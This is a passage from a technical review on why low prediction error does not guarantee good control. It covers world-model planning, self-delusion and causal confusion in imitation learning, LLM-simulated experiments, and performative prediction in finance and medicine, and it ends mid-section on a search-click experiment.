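Errors in some variables also harm control more than errors in others. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal while irrelevant objects move around. They added noise to a perfect model's predictions of either the relevant or the irrelevant variables. With two models whose total errors differed by only 1%, the agent reached the goal 97% and 37% of the time. This example has no confounding, so removing confounding would not have helped the worse model.

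An error that is the same for every plan can be harmless, but it can also make the controller pick the wrong plan. Suppose the target is 20°C and two plans would lead to 20°C and 18°C. If the forecaster's predictions are two degrees too high for both, it predicts 22°C and 20°C, so the controller picks the second plan, even though the response gain is exactly 1.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, tested four families of models on four simulated control tasks. They measured the error shared by all plans and the error in the differences between plans. The shared error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model family and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences improved the ranking of plans more than correcting only the shared error did, although it left a larger total error. They also tested a fifth model by carrying out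 the selected actions, and correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks. A designer therefore cannot assume that correcting the same kind of error will always work better.

In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) tested whether further training that improves a model's predictions also improves planning. They continued to train a model for a task in which an agent pushes a block into place. The first extra round of training reduced the one-step prediction error by 32% and raised the success rate from 90% to 94.4%. Four more rounds reduced the error by another 11%, but the success rate stayed about the same. Across the 15 models saved after the first round or later, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. In a navigation task, a 93% reduction in error did not measurably improve planning.

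These results are better evidence of diminishing returns than of a conflict between prediction and control. In the pushing task, the first and largest improvement in prediction came with better planning. Each evaluation used only 50 trials, which Cheung and He acknowledge is too few to detect differences smaller than about four to seven percentage points.

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports a case in which the model with the lowest one-step error was the worst of three at long-range planning. The models also differed in how much history they used, which may explain the result.

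Training directly for better predicted effects has not yet solved the problem. Min and colleagues compared six training objectives in 72 runs. They found that some objectives made the predicted differences between plans more accurate, but they could not confirm that any improved control of the simulated systems over ordinary training of the same length.

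## Does the gap affect sequence models that act after learning from others' records?

The heating controllers forecast the results of many plans and carried out the best one. An agent can also act without planning, as when a model that has learned to predict an expert's next action carries out its own predictions. Language models likewise start out by learning to predict text that people wrote. A model that predicts an expert perfectly may still do badly when it acts in the expert's place.

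### The prize and the frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the problem with an example involving two boxes. One box contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew.

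Every opened box in the records contains a prize, so the model learns that P(prize | box) = 1 for both boxes. This is correct for predicting the expert. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, because the expert opened each box equally often, and it still predicts a prize with certainty. With θ for the prize's location, the true chance is

P(prize | do(box)) = Σ_θ P(θ) · P(prize | θ, box) = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½

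The location is a confounder because it affects both the expert's choice and the result. If a prize counts as 1 and a frog as 0, the model's forecast has a statistical risk of 0 and a causal risk of 0.5. A forecaster that always predicts 0.5 has a statistical risk and a causal risk of 0.25 each.

The model goes wrong in what it infers about θ. Ortega and colleagues compare two formulas for the probability of θ after an action a and an observation o:

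P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) P(a | θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

The formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ). This factor should be included if the expert chose a, because the choice reveals what the expert knew, but left out if the model chose a, because a guess contains no information about where the prize is. Including it in the second case treats the model's own actions as evidence about the world, an error Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

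In the box example, opening the box corrects the error. In longer tasks the error can survive the evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine in 60% of rounds and each of the others in 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. Compared with any other machine, the loss makes machine 3 three times less likely to be the best. But an expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best, so a model that counts its own choice as evidence ends up doubling the odds. The table shows the probability it gives to machine 3:

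| Losses in a row on machine 3 | Own choices count as evidence | Own choices count as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the model treated its choices as evidence, it settled on the wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of those two, it played the same machine 19 times, though it paid out only five times. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines and by the end of all three runs was mostly playing the best one.

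### When the error disappears

If the model's inputs include everything that influenced the expert's choice, both formulas give the same answer. In the box example, the choice of box adds no information about θ if θ is already an input. The error also becomes negligible if the model's observations contain enough information to infer what the expert knew.

In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's own words are actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked about a research paper and guesses that the author is "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing usually know who it is, so a model that learned from their writing may treat its own guess as good evidence and build the rest of its answer on it. The model would not have needed to guess if the user had pasted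 in the paper's title page.

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method, called counterfactual teaching, that removes the error. The model chooses an action, and the expert then reveals what they would have done. The training rewards the model for having given the expert's action a high probability, but the episode continues with the model's own choice. In the box example, the model would open box 1, learn that the expert would have opened box 2, and find the frog. It would learn that its own choices are not evidence of where the prize is.

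This requires an expert who is present during training, because recordings alone are generally not enough. If the model opens box 1 where the recorded expert opened box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A different recording in which the expert opened box 1 doesn't help, because the prize was somewhere else that day. More recordings would have the same defect, just as more months of advertising records did when demand was hidden. The designer therefore has to add assumptions about what the expert knew.

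### Copying the wrong cue

An imitator can also fail because it is given too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that learns to drive from camera images can predict the driver's braking from the light. It will then brake only when the light is on, and since the light comes on only when the car brakes, it may never start braking. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to learn to brake in response to pedestrians instead, and drives better.

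Held-out recordings don't expose the mistake, because the expert is driving in those too. Suppose the expert switches between braking and not braking once every 20 time steps. A network that repeats the previous action is right 95% of the time on the recordings, but if it controls the car and starts with the brake off, it will never brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as a widespread form of causal confusion.

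De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the previous action to the inputs of networks that imitated experts at two control tasks and three Atari games. With this extra input, the networks needed far more demonstrations to reach the same score or never reached it. In the game Pong, the extra input lowered the error on held-out recordings and also lowered the score in play. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game, which compared networks with and without the car's past path as an input:

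| Network | Error on held-out driving (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past path | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network that predicted the expert's driving better drove worse on every measure, though the numbers of interventions and collisions varied widely. De Haan and colleagues attribute the result to causal confusion, which fits the pattern, but the experiment did not test the cause.

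Their remedy uses interventions. They trained one network to imitate the expert with random subsets of its inputs switched off, then let it act with different subsets and kept the inputs associated with high rewards. In the two control tasks, this identified the right inputs after tens of trial runs. It also restored the lost performance in two of the Atari games and improved performance in the third. The researchers had planted the misleading cue in these tests, which made it easier to isolate than whatever misleads a network on a real road.

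The problem has persisted since these early networks. In *CIVIL*'s (2025) example, a robot learns to pick up a cup from demonstrations in which a bowl is always beside the cup, so the robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) calls causal confusion a common problem and uses records of where the human demonstrator was looking to steer the network towards the relevant parts of the image.

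### Mistaking luck for skill

Copying an average expert yields average results, so some developers train a model to predict actions from both the situation and the total reward that followed in the recorded run. The Decision Transformer is the best-known example. The user enters a high reward and carries out the action the model predicts.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this goes wrong when chance affects the reward. Their records contain equal numbers of three actions. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The remaining gamble is worse on average and never pays exactly 1. Of the runs that earned 1, two thirds therefore took the safe action and one third gambled. A model that receives 1 as its target copies these proportions and earns on average

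⅔ · 1 + ⅓ · (−2.5) = −0.17

This example has no hidden variables and the recorded actions were random, so P(reward | action) equals P(reward | do(action)). A model that forecast the reward of each action would face no confounding and would favour the safe one. Low causal risk does not prevent the mistake in this example, which is to choose actions using P(action | reward). That distribution describes how successful runs began and ignores the runs that began the same way and failed.

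In the experiment, the Decision Transformer scored −0.02 at best, while a method that estimates the value of each action scored the maximum of 1 after learning from the same records. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the Decision Transformer won 57% of games and did no better with all five million recorded steps than with 5% of them. A third test, with the game Connect Four, is hard to interpret because the paper's table lists the Decision Transformer's best average score as 0.8, but its text gives a maximum of 0.2.

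Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a model of this kind reliably reaches a target only if selecting the runs that reached it leaves the odds of chance events unchanged. A target reward of 1 fails this condition, because every gamble in the runs that earned 1 was a winning one. Their method groups the runs so that knowing a run's group doesn't help predict chance events, then replaces each run's reward with its group's average. The gambles that happened to earn 1 now count as −2.5, and a model given a target of 1 chooses the safe action. The method won 81% of the 2048 games.

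### Training on the model's own actions

Douglas and colleagues describe a related failure in which the model acts as if a worse player will take over. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Among random players, an eighth play three diamonds and win, and a quarter start with a heart and win, so only a third of winners started with a diamond. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time, although it would always win if it started with a diamond, because it would then play two more.

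The proposed fix is to let the model play, retrain it on its own games, and repeat. The model now always wins after a diamond, so each round of retraining doubles the odds that it starts with one, and the share of games that start with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that the process converges on the best strategy in the limit, and they found the expected improvement in small Decision Transformers that played simple games. By the same calculation, the gambler above would gamble less often, with the share falling from 1/3 to 1/5 and 1/9, but it would take real losses during the retraining.

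Retraining on the model's own records also removes self-delusion, because those records are interventional data, much as a heating controller's own actions supply excitation. When the model opens boxes at random, it finds frogs half the time, and a model trained on those runs learns the correct probability of finding the prize, ½. It still can't predict which box holds the prize. If half the training data still came from the expert and wasn't labeled as such, the model would learn ¾ instead.

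Ortega and colleagues warn of the opposite effect, that a language model's errors become more entrenched if its text ends up in the data for its next round of training. The two claims are compatible because the outcome depends on whether the new data include the consequences of the model's actions. A record of opening box 1 and finding a frog corrects the model. A web page that names Maxwell as the author, with no reaction from anyone who knows better, adds more false evidence. Developers of AI assistants usually train their models further on the models' own answers, using people's ratings or other feedback. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this helps partly by reducing these two errors, but they did not test it on language models.

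### Learning to experiment by imitation

Records of other people's actions can contain experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained an agent purely by having it imitate an expert who experiments. Each episode has five variables, A to E, and a new random causal graph. The expert sets each variable in turn, observes the effect on the others, works out the graph, and then chooses the intervention that most raises a target variable.

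In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, E depended mainly on D, and the agent had to run its own experiments and then raise E. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of simple rules did, including rules based on correlations. Observing the variables without intervening was not enough. In a version with ten variables, the agent also learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even when it had never seen that combination marked before.

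This does not contradict Ortega and colleagues, because the expert in these records has no private knowledge. The order of the experiments doesn't depend on the graph, and the final choice depends only on results that the agent can also see, so the condition that nothing relevant is hidden holds. The agent imitates the expert's way of finding things out and applies it to graphs it hasn't seen before.

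Lampinen and colleagues use the result to answer Pearl's argument that a system which only fits observed data cannot reason about interventions. In their view, data from an experiment remain interventional even when somebody reads about the experiment instead of running it. The text that language models learn from contains many scientific papers and accounts of people debugging programs.

They tested this with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. The model had to find out by experiment whether color, shape or texture earned a reward. In the four worked examples in its prompt, only two of the three properties ever mattered. Chinchilla could solve new episodes in which the third property mattered, but only if the examples included explanations and reasoning. The test is modest by the standards of today's models, and the causal graphs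 in the other experiments were small and had no feedback loops.

### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent has small regret under a large enough set of interventions, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from its decisions alone. Regret is the difference between the best achievable expected payoff and the agent's own. They take this to show that the agent must have learned such a model, however it came to do well.

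Suppose an agent bets each week on whether a shop will reach its sales target, and a correct bet pays 1. We tell the agent that head office will switch on the advertising with probability q, and that otherwise the shop will close and miss the target. If the shop reaches its target with probability p when the advertising is on, its overall chance of success is q · p, and the agent should bet on success when this is above ½. If the agent always makes the best bet and switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, which is P(target | do(advertising)). If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, the switch can come anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so we know only that p lies between about 0.76 and 0.84. The proof uses many such mixtures to recover every causal link among the variables that affect the payoff. For small regrets, the error grows in proportion to the regret.

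The theorem needs the following assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't change the variables that determine its payoff. Betting on sales qualifies, but setting the advertising budget does not.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves. If one bet were always best, the agent's choices would reveal nothing.
- The regret stays small for all mixtures of local interventions, which set or transform a variable without regard to the others. They cover every variable that affects the payoff, including those that the agent cannot observe.
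- The environment is not one of the rare, finely tuned cases in which a variable affects the spread of the payoff but never its average.

Few real agents have faced anything close to that range of interventions, and low statistical risk does not make up for this. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts have learned part of the causal model. They also point out that rewarding an agent for robustness doesn't guarantee that it will learn one. If the training data do not identify the causal model, no agent can learn it from them, so by the theorem no agent can be robust. We therefore cannot use the result to predict whether a particular training method will succeed.

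The restriction to decisions that don't change the agent's surroundings excludes most of the agents people are interested in. Richens and Everitt expect that it can be lifted. *General agents contain world models* (2025) studies agents whose actions do change their surroundings, and gives a procedure for recovering a model of those surroundings from the agent's choices. It also proves that an agent can make the best choice for the immediate step without having learned how its actions change its surroundings.

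The theorem is about what an outsider could reconstruct from an agent's decisions. Finding information inside an agent, as in Bai's probes of forecasters, is much weaker evidence. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined agents in a small grid world and found that task-relevant information often remained available inside the model even when it acted badly. Editing the agent's written reasoning strongly changed which action it preferred, while editing an internal representation that predicted how decisively it would act had much less effect. An agent's earlier words can therefore affect its next action, which self-delusion requires. The experiment did not test whether the agent also treats those words as evidence about the world.

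### Experiments on simulated people

Companies and social scientists now use language models to simulate consumers or survey respondents, and change one detail of the prompt to measure its effect. Changing that detail can also change how the model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open, because the detail usually came with others in the training text. The comparison may therefore not isolate the detail's effect as a randomized experiment would, even though the researcher chooses the detail.

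Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, showed this with prices. They prompted GPT-4o mini to act as a shopper who sees one of 40 grocery products at a price between zero and twice the normal one. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and the competing product, and a later expiry date. It inferred the circumstances from the price, like the passer-by who sees a shop's high price. They also put the purchase question to about 1,000 Americans, who were less willing to buy at higher prices, whereas the simulated shoppers' demand first rose with the price and then fell, even when the unrealistic price of zero was excluded.

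Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, express the problem as a formula. Let L be the traits in the prompt, X the traits it leaves open, A the treatment and Y the response. The simulation estimates

E[Y | A = a, L] = Σ_x P(X = x | A = a, L) · E[Y | A = a, X = x, L]

while a randomized experiment would use the weights P(X = x | L), which are the same for every treatment. Lin and colleagues describe a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two AI health coaches, one of which is more technical. With made-up numbers, suppose athletes would rate either coach 6 out of 10 and other men would rate either coach 8. The coaches are equally good. But if technical talk leads the model to play an athlete 80% of the time, and plainer talk only 30%, the average ratings are 6.4 and 7.4, and the plainer coach seems a full point better. Bai describes the same mechanism in numerical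 forecasters, which infer higher demand from a higher advertising plan.

To detect such drift, Lin and colleagues asked the simulated people about things the treatment should not change, such as their race or citizenship. In the coaching example, one could ask whether the man is an athlete, and the answers would differ by 50 percentage points. Lin and colleagues tested six models, including Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on opinion surveys that opened with a leading statement and on conversations about books and films. Most models' answers shifted with the treatment. Some of the questions are less suitable than race, because a leading statement might also change how real people describe their politics.

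Lin and colleagues suggest that drift is a by-product of a model's skill at inferring context, and note that the two smallest and oldest models drifted very little in the film conversations. But in the surveys the smallest model drifted most, so it is unclear whether drift will get worse as models improve.

One remedy is to specify more traits in the prompt, as an analyst would adjust for confounders. Lin and colleagues had the model fill in missing traits under both treatments, then picked one answer at random and used it for both. General traits such as region, income and education sometimes increased the drift. Traits related to the topic usually reduced it, but one model hardly improved in the conversations. The estimated effects stabilized after a few rounds, which is reassuring but doesn't prove they were right. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) gives a small example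 of how unstated traits can shift. Changing only a simulated customer's attitude to risk also changed the color of phone case the customer chose.

Gui and Toubia object that every detail added to the prompt also draws the model's attention. A real shopper may not think about a rival product's price, but mentioning that price in the prompt makes the simulated shopper consider it. They recommend describing the experiment to the model instead, which researchers avoid doing with human subjects. If the prompt says that the researcher is varying the price, the price is no longer a clue about the shop. Describing the experiment improved the results for every model they tested. This is also consistent with Lampinen and colleagues' argument, since a model can use the description only if it has learned from text what an experiment is.

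Simulated experiments can be useful even without such repairs. Gui and Toubia cite a study by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 US experiments, in which GPT-4's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. GPT-4 also consistently overestimated the effects, an error that a correlation does not measure. This error matters to a researcher who needs the size of an effect, but less to one who only wants to know which of several messages will work best. Lifelike answers do not show that the estimates are sound, as the title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) states. They show that the model reproduces how traits and opinions occur together, which is the associational part of the task.

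## What happens when a published prediction changes the outcome it is scored on?

A published forecast can change events simply because people hear it. For example, depositors may rush to withdraw their money after hearing a forecast that their bank will fail. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In one of their examples, a lender predicts that an applicant will probably default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

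Their theory starts from a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data that arise when a predictor with parameters θ is in use. The performative risk is the predictor's expected loss on those data:

PR(θ) = E[loss of θ on data from D(θ)]

The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the distribution of outcomes. The theory assumes that the map from parameters to distributions stays fixed, so using the same predictor again would produce the same distribution.

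### A forecast of bank failures

Suppose an agency publishes one number θ each year, its forecast of the probability that a small bank will fail. If θ were 0, a fifth of small banks would still fail. A higher θ alarms depositors, which raises the true probability to 0.2 + 0.4θ. The loss is squared error, with a failure counted as 1 and a survival as 0.

The failure rate in the agency's old records is 20%, so it publishes a forecast of 0.2. That year 28% of the banks fail. The agency retrains on the new data and publishes 0.28, and 31.2% fail. With repeated retraining, the forecasts approach 1/3, where the forecast and the failure rate agree. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable. It is the best forecast for the data it produces, so retraining would leave it unchanged.

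Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, split the loss of such a forecast into two parts. With p for the true probability,

expected loss = (θ − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part measures how far off the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is largest when p is ½.

| Published forecast | Banks that fail | (θ − p)² | p(1 − p) | Expected loss |
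|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 28% | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.208 |
| 0.28 | 31.2% | 0.001 | 0.215 | 0.216 |
| 0.312 | 32.5% | 0.000 | 0.219 | 0.219 |
| 1/3 | 33.3% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

Each round of retraining brings the forecast closer to the failure rate but also increases the loss, because the outcome becomes harder to predict. The expected loss is 0.2 + 0.2θ², which is lowest when θ is 0. The performatively optimal forecast (the one with the lowest performative risk) is therefore that no bank will fail, even though one in five banks fails when that forecast is published.

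The false forecast also saves banks in this example, but only by coincidence. Suppose weaker banks fail with probability 0.4 + 0.4θ. The stable forecast for them is 2/3, again with a loss of 0.222. The optimal forecast is 1, which lowers the loss to 0.200 but raises the share of banks that fail from two-thirds to 80%.

Tsoy and colleagues show that, in general, the optimal forecast is more extreme than the true probability if the forecast makes the event more likely, and closer to 50% if the forecast makes it less likely. They also consider forecasts scored before people have time to react, as can happen with traffic predictions updated every few minutes. The best single forecast is then accurate, but a forecaster that also counts its loss in later rounds can lower its total loss by distorting its first forecast. These results don't show whether ordinary training would find such forecasts.

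Perdomo and colleagues give an example with two groups. Suppose an event would happen to 60% of one group and 40% of the other if the forecast for both were 50%. Each percentage point that a forecast moves away from 50% moves the true rate by 0.3 points in the same direction. The stable forecasts are about 64% and 36%. The optimal forecasts, which have the lowest loss, are 75% and 25%, although the event then happens to only 67.5% and 32.5%. The optimal forecasts therefore widen the difference between the groups and also overstate it.

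### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable predictor if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map, the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters. The earth mover's distance measures this shift as the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by how far it moves. The loss function determines γ and β. A large γ means the loss rises steeply on either side of its minimum, and a large β means the slope of the loss can change quickly when the data or the parameters change.

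Under this condition, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable predictor by at most εβ/γ. For the bank forecasts, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.4, so εβ/γ is 0.4. The distances from 1/3 are 0.133, 0.053 and 0.021, each 40% of the one before.

Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions on the loss and the sensitivity is not met. Suppose an event is certain to happen if its forecast probability is below ½ and certain not to happen otherwise. An analyst who starts by publishing 0 will see the event happen and switch to 1, then see it not happen and switch back to 0, and will keep alternating. No forecast is stable, and the optimal forecast is ½, even though the event never happens when ½ is published.

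*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic example. After a concert, a navigation app predicts that a country road will be faster than the partly blocked main road. In response, so many drivers take the country road that it becomes the slower one.

If people react only weakly, the stable and optimal predictors cannot be far apart. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. For the bank forecasts, this bound is 0.4 and the true distance is 0.33. The bound is small only if ε is small relative to γ.

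Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, an analyst can check stability by retraining a predictor on the data it brings about and seeing whether it changes, but checking optimality requires knowing what data every other predictor would have brought about. An ordinary test on held-out records can rank forecasts in the wrong order. In records from a year when the agency published 1/3, a forecast of 0 has an error of 0.333, compared with 0.222 for the published forecast. If the agency had published 0, that forecast's error would have been 0.200.

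The agency might estimate the response from its own history. When it raised its forecast from 0.2 to 0.28, the failure rate rose from 28% to 31.2%, which gives the correct slope of 0.032/0.08 = 0.4. This calculation assumes that the response is linear and that nothing else changed between the two years. Comparing different banks in the same year would be less reliable if the agency gave riskier banks higher forecasts, because risk would then affect both the forecast and the failure rate. To measure the response reliably, the agency would need excitation, such as small random changes to its forecasts.

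### Why performative risk is not causal risk

When forecasters are compared on the causal risk G, somebody sets one of their inputs, such as a price, and they all predict the same outcomes. For performative risk, the prediction is itself the intervention, so each forecaster has different outcomes to predict. An agency that knows exactly how loan losses and interest rates affect banks would have a low causal risk, but it could still publish a prediction of 0.2 in a year when 28% of the banks will fail.

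Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, write performative risk in do-notation:

E[loss | do(D = 1, Θ = θ)]

In their notation, D = 1 means that the predictor is in use and D = 0 means that nobody uses it. Perdomo and colleagues' theory leaves out the D = 0 case, which we need to ask whether introducing a predictor did any good.

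Methods that correct for other distribution shifts work for only some performative effects. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, distinguishes two kinds of shift. A model that sorts incoming patients by urgency may change which patients come to a hospital without changing how symptoms relate to illness. Reweighting the old records can correct for this kind, called covariate shift. A model that predicts readmission may prompt a follow-up visit that keeps the patient out of hospital. This changes the outcome for patients with the same characteristics, so reweighting by those characteristics cannot correct for it.

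### Models that stay accurate while patients get worse

Doctors sometimes reserve a burdensome or scarce treatment for the patients with the best outlook. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how a prediction model can make this harmful without appearing to fail. In their example, a medical center has been giving radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects. It decides to treat only patients whom a model expects to live longest. Fast-growing tumors are deadlier, but they also respond better to radiotherapy. With invented survival rates and two groups of equal size:

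| | Slow-growing tumor | Fast-growing tumor |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after six months, with radiotherapy | 70% | 50% |
| Alive after six months, without it | 70% | 30% |

The model learns from the old records, in which everyone received radiotherapy, so it correctly predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and 70% for the other group. The center now treats only patients with a predicted survival above 60%. Survival among patients with fast-growing tumors falls to 30%, while the other group keeps a treatment that doesn't help them live longer.

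Medical researchers often judge such models by the AUC, a measure of discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outcome than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because withholding treatment has widened the difference between the groups. Someone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

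Retraining would make the harm harder to notice. A retrained model would predict 30% for fast-growing tumors, which is now correct, and its expected squared error would be 0.21, lower than the original model's 0.23 before the center used it. The new predictions would lead to the same treatment decisions, so the retrained model would be performatively stable.

A beneficial model can look worse for the same reason. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 40% risk of a heart attack and half have a 10% risk, and nobody receives preventive treatment. A model identifies the high-risk patients, doctors treat them, and their risk falls to 15%. The share of patients who have a heart attack falls from 25% to 12.5%, but the model's AUC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.56.

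van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. There, three facts are enough to tell whether the model helped or harmed: whether the predicted outcome is desirable, whether doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and whether the AUC rose or fell. In numerical experiments, harm occurred together with a rising AUC even when treatment effects were moderate and similar for all patients. The AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. They left it to later work to extend the rule to models with many features and to doctors who already varied treatment from patient to patient.

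Checking calibration would have revealed a change in both examples. A model is calibrated if, for example, the event happens to 40% of the patients given a predicted risk of 40%. The original radiotherapy model predicted 50% survival for a group in which 30% now survive, and the heart model predicted a 40% risk for a group in which 15% now have heart attacks. But a loss of calibration doesn't show whether the change was good or bad.

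van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, then for every kind of patient either the treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That conclusion is too strong if treatment has costs that the predicted outcome leaves out. Withholding radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumors would leave their survival at 70%, so the model would stay calibrated, and it would spare them the side effects. Kleinberg and colleagues' proposal to avoid futile hip and knee replacements relies on predictions of this kind, since the operation has little influence on the later deaths that they predicted.

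### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

The heart model's predictions are self-defeating, which is what its users want. Some US school districts similarly predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can help those pupils. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that when the help works, such a model becomes harder to train and evaluate, because the pupils it marked as high-risk graduate more often than it predicted.

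It is hard to prove that a real forecast made itself wrong, because nobody observes what would have happened without it. A widely used commercial model for predicting sepsis may be an example. When Wong and colleagues tested it on hospital patients in 2021, it was poor at distinguishing patients who developed sepsis from those who did not (a low AUC). van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for such results. The model may not work well in new hospitals, or doctors may have acted on its predictions and prevented some of the cases. Withdrawing the model because of its low AUC would be right if it works poorly in new hospitals, but a mistake if doctors were using it to prevent sepsis.

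### Retraining on patients the model helped to treat

Hospitals often retrain models to keep them accurate. Suppose the clinic retrains its heart model after a year of successful prevention, and the new model predicts a 15% risk for the high-risk group. If doctors treat only patients with a predicted risk above 20%, they will stop treating this group, and its risk will return to 40%. The next retraining will restore the treatment, and the one after that will remove it. The cutoff makes the doctors' response abrupt, as in the example of the event with no stable forecast.

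Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a loop that does not reverse itself. In their hypothetical case, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with a chance of at least 10%, so the patient doesn't get it and dies. After several years of such decisions, the hospital retrains the model, which now predicts a 0% chance for these patients. Even if the machines have improved enough to save many of them, the hospital can't learn this from the new records, which lack overlap because they include no such patients who received ECMO.

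The most direct evidence on retraining comes from a simulation by Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023). According to OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023), they used 130,000 critical care admissions at two large health systems, in New York and Boston, to study three situations: a hospital retrains a model it has already used, creates a new model after another has been in use, or uses two models at the same time. They found that using predictive models can change the conditions they learned from and so make them perform worse.

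The second and third situations matter because successful treatments prompted by one model also change the records that another model learns from. In *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, published by Mount Sinai, Vaid warned of a "model-eat-model world" and recommended that hospitals track which patients' care a prediction has influenced. The study simulated the doctors' responses, so it doesn't show how often real hospitals have this problem.

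Van Amsterdam and colleagues, like Balcarcel and colleagues, recommend predicting each patient's outcome under a specified treatment. In the heart example, the model would predict a 40% risk without treatment and a 15% risk with it. These risks stay the same when doctors change whom they treat, so retraining would not make the model oscillate. But estimating them from the clinic's records would still require overlap and adjustment for confounders. A model with a low causal risk can solve a performative problem if its predictions affect patients only through a treatment that the model includes.

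### What people click on

A search engine's ranking is in effect a prediction of which result a user wants, and it is often scored by clicks. But users also tend to click on whatever is at the top. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this effect with a randomized experiment. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that rearranged search results before the page appeared. For each search, the extension chose at random among the normal page and six altered versions, some of which swapped two of the top three results. Over five months they collected 45,625 usable clicks, about 99% of them on Google.

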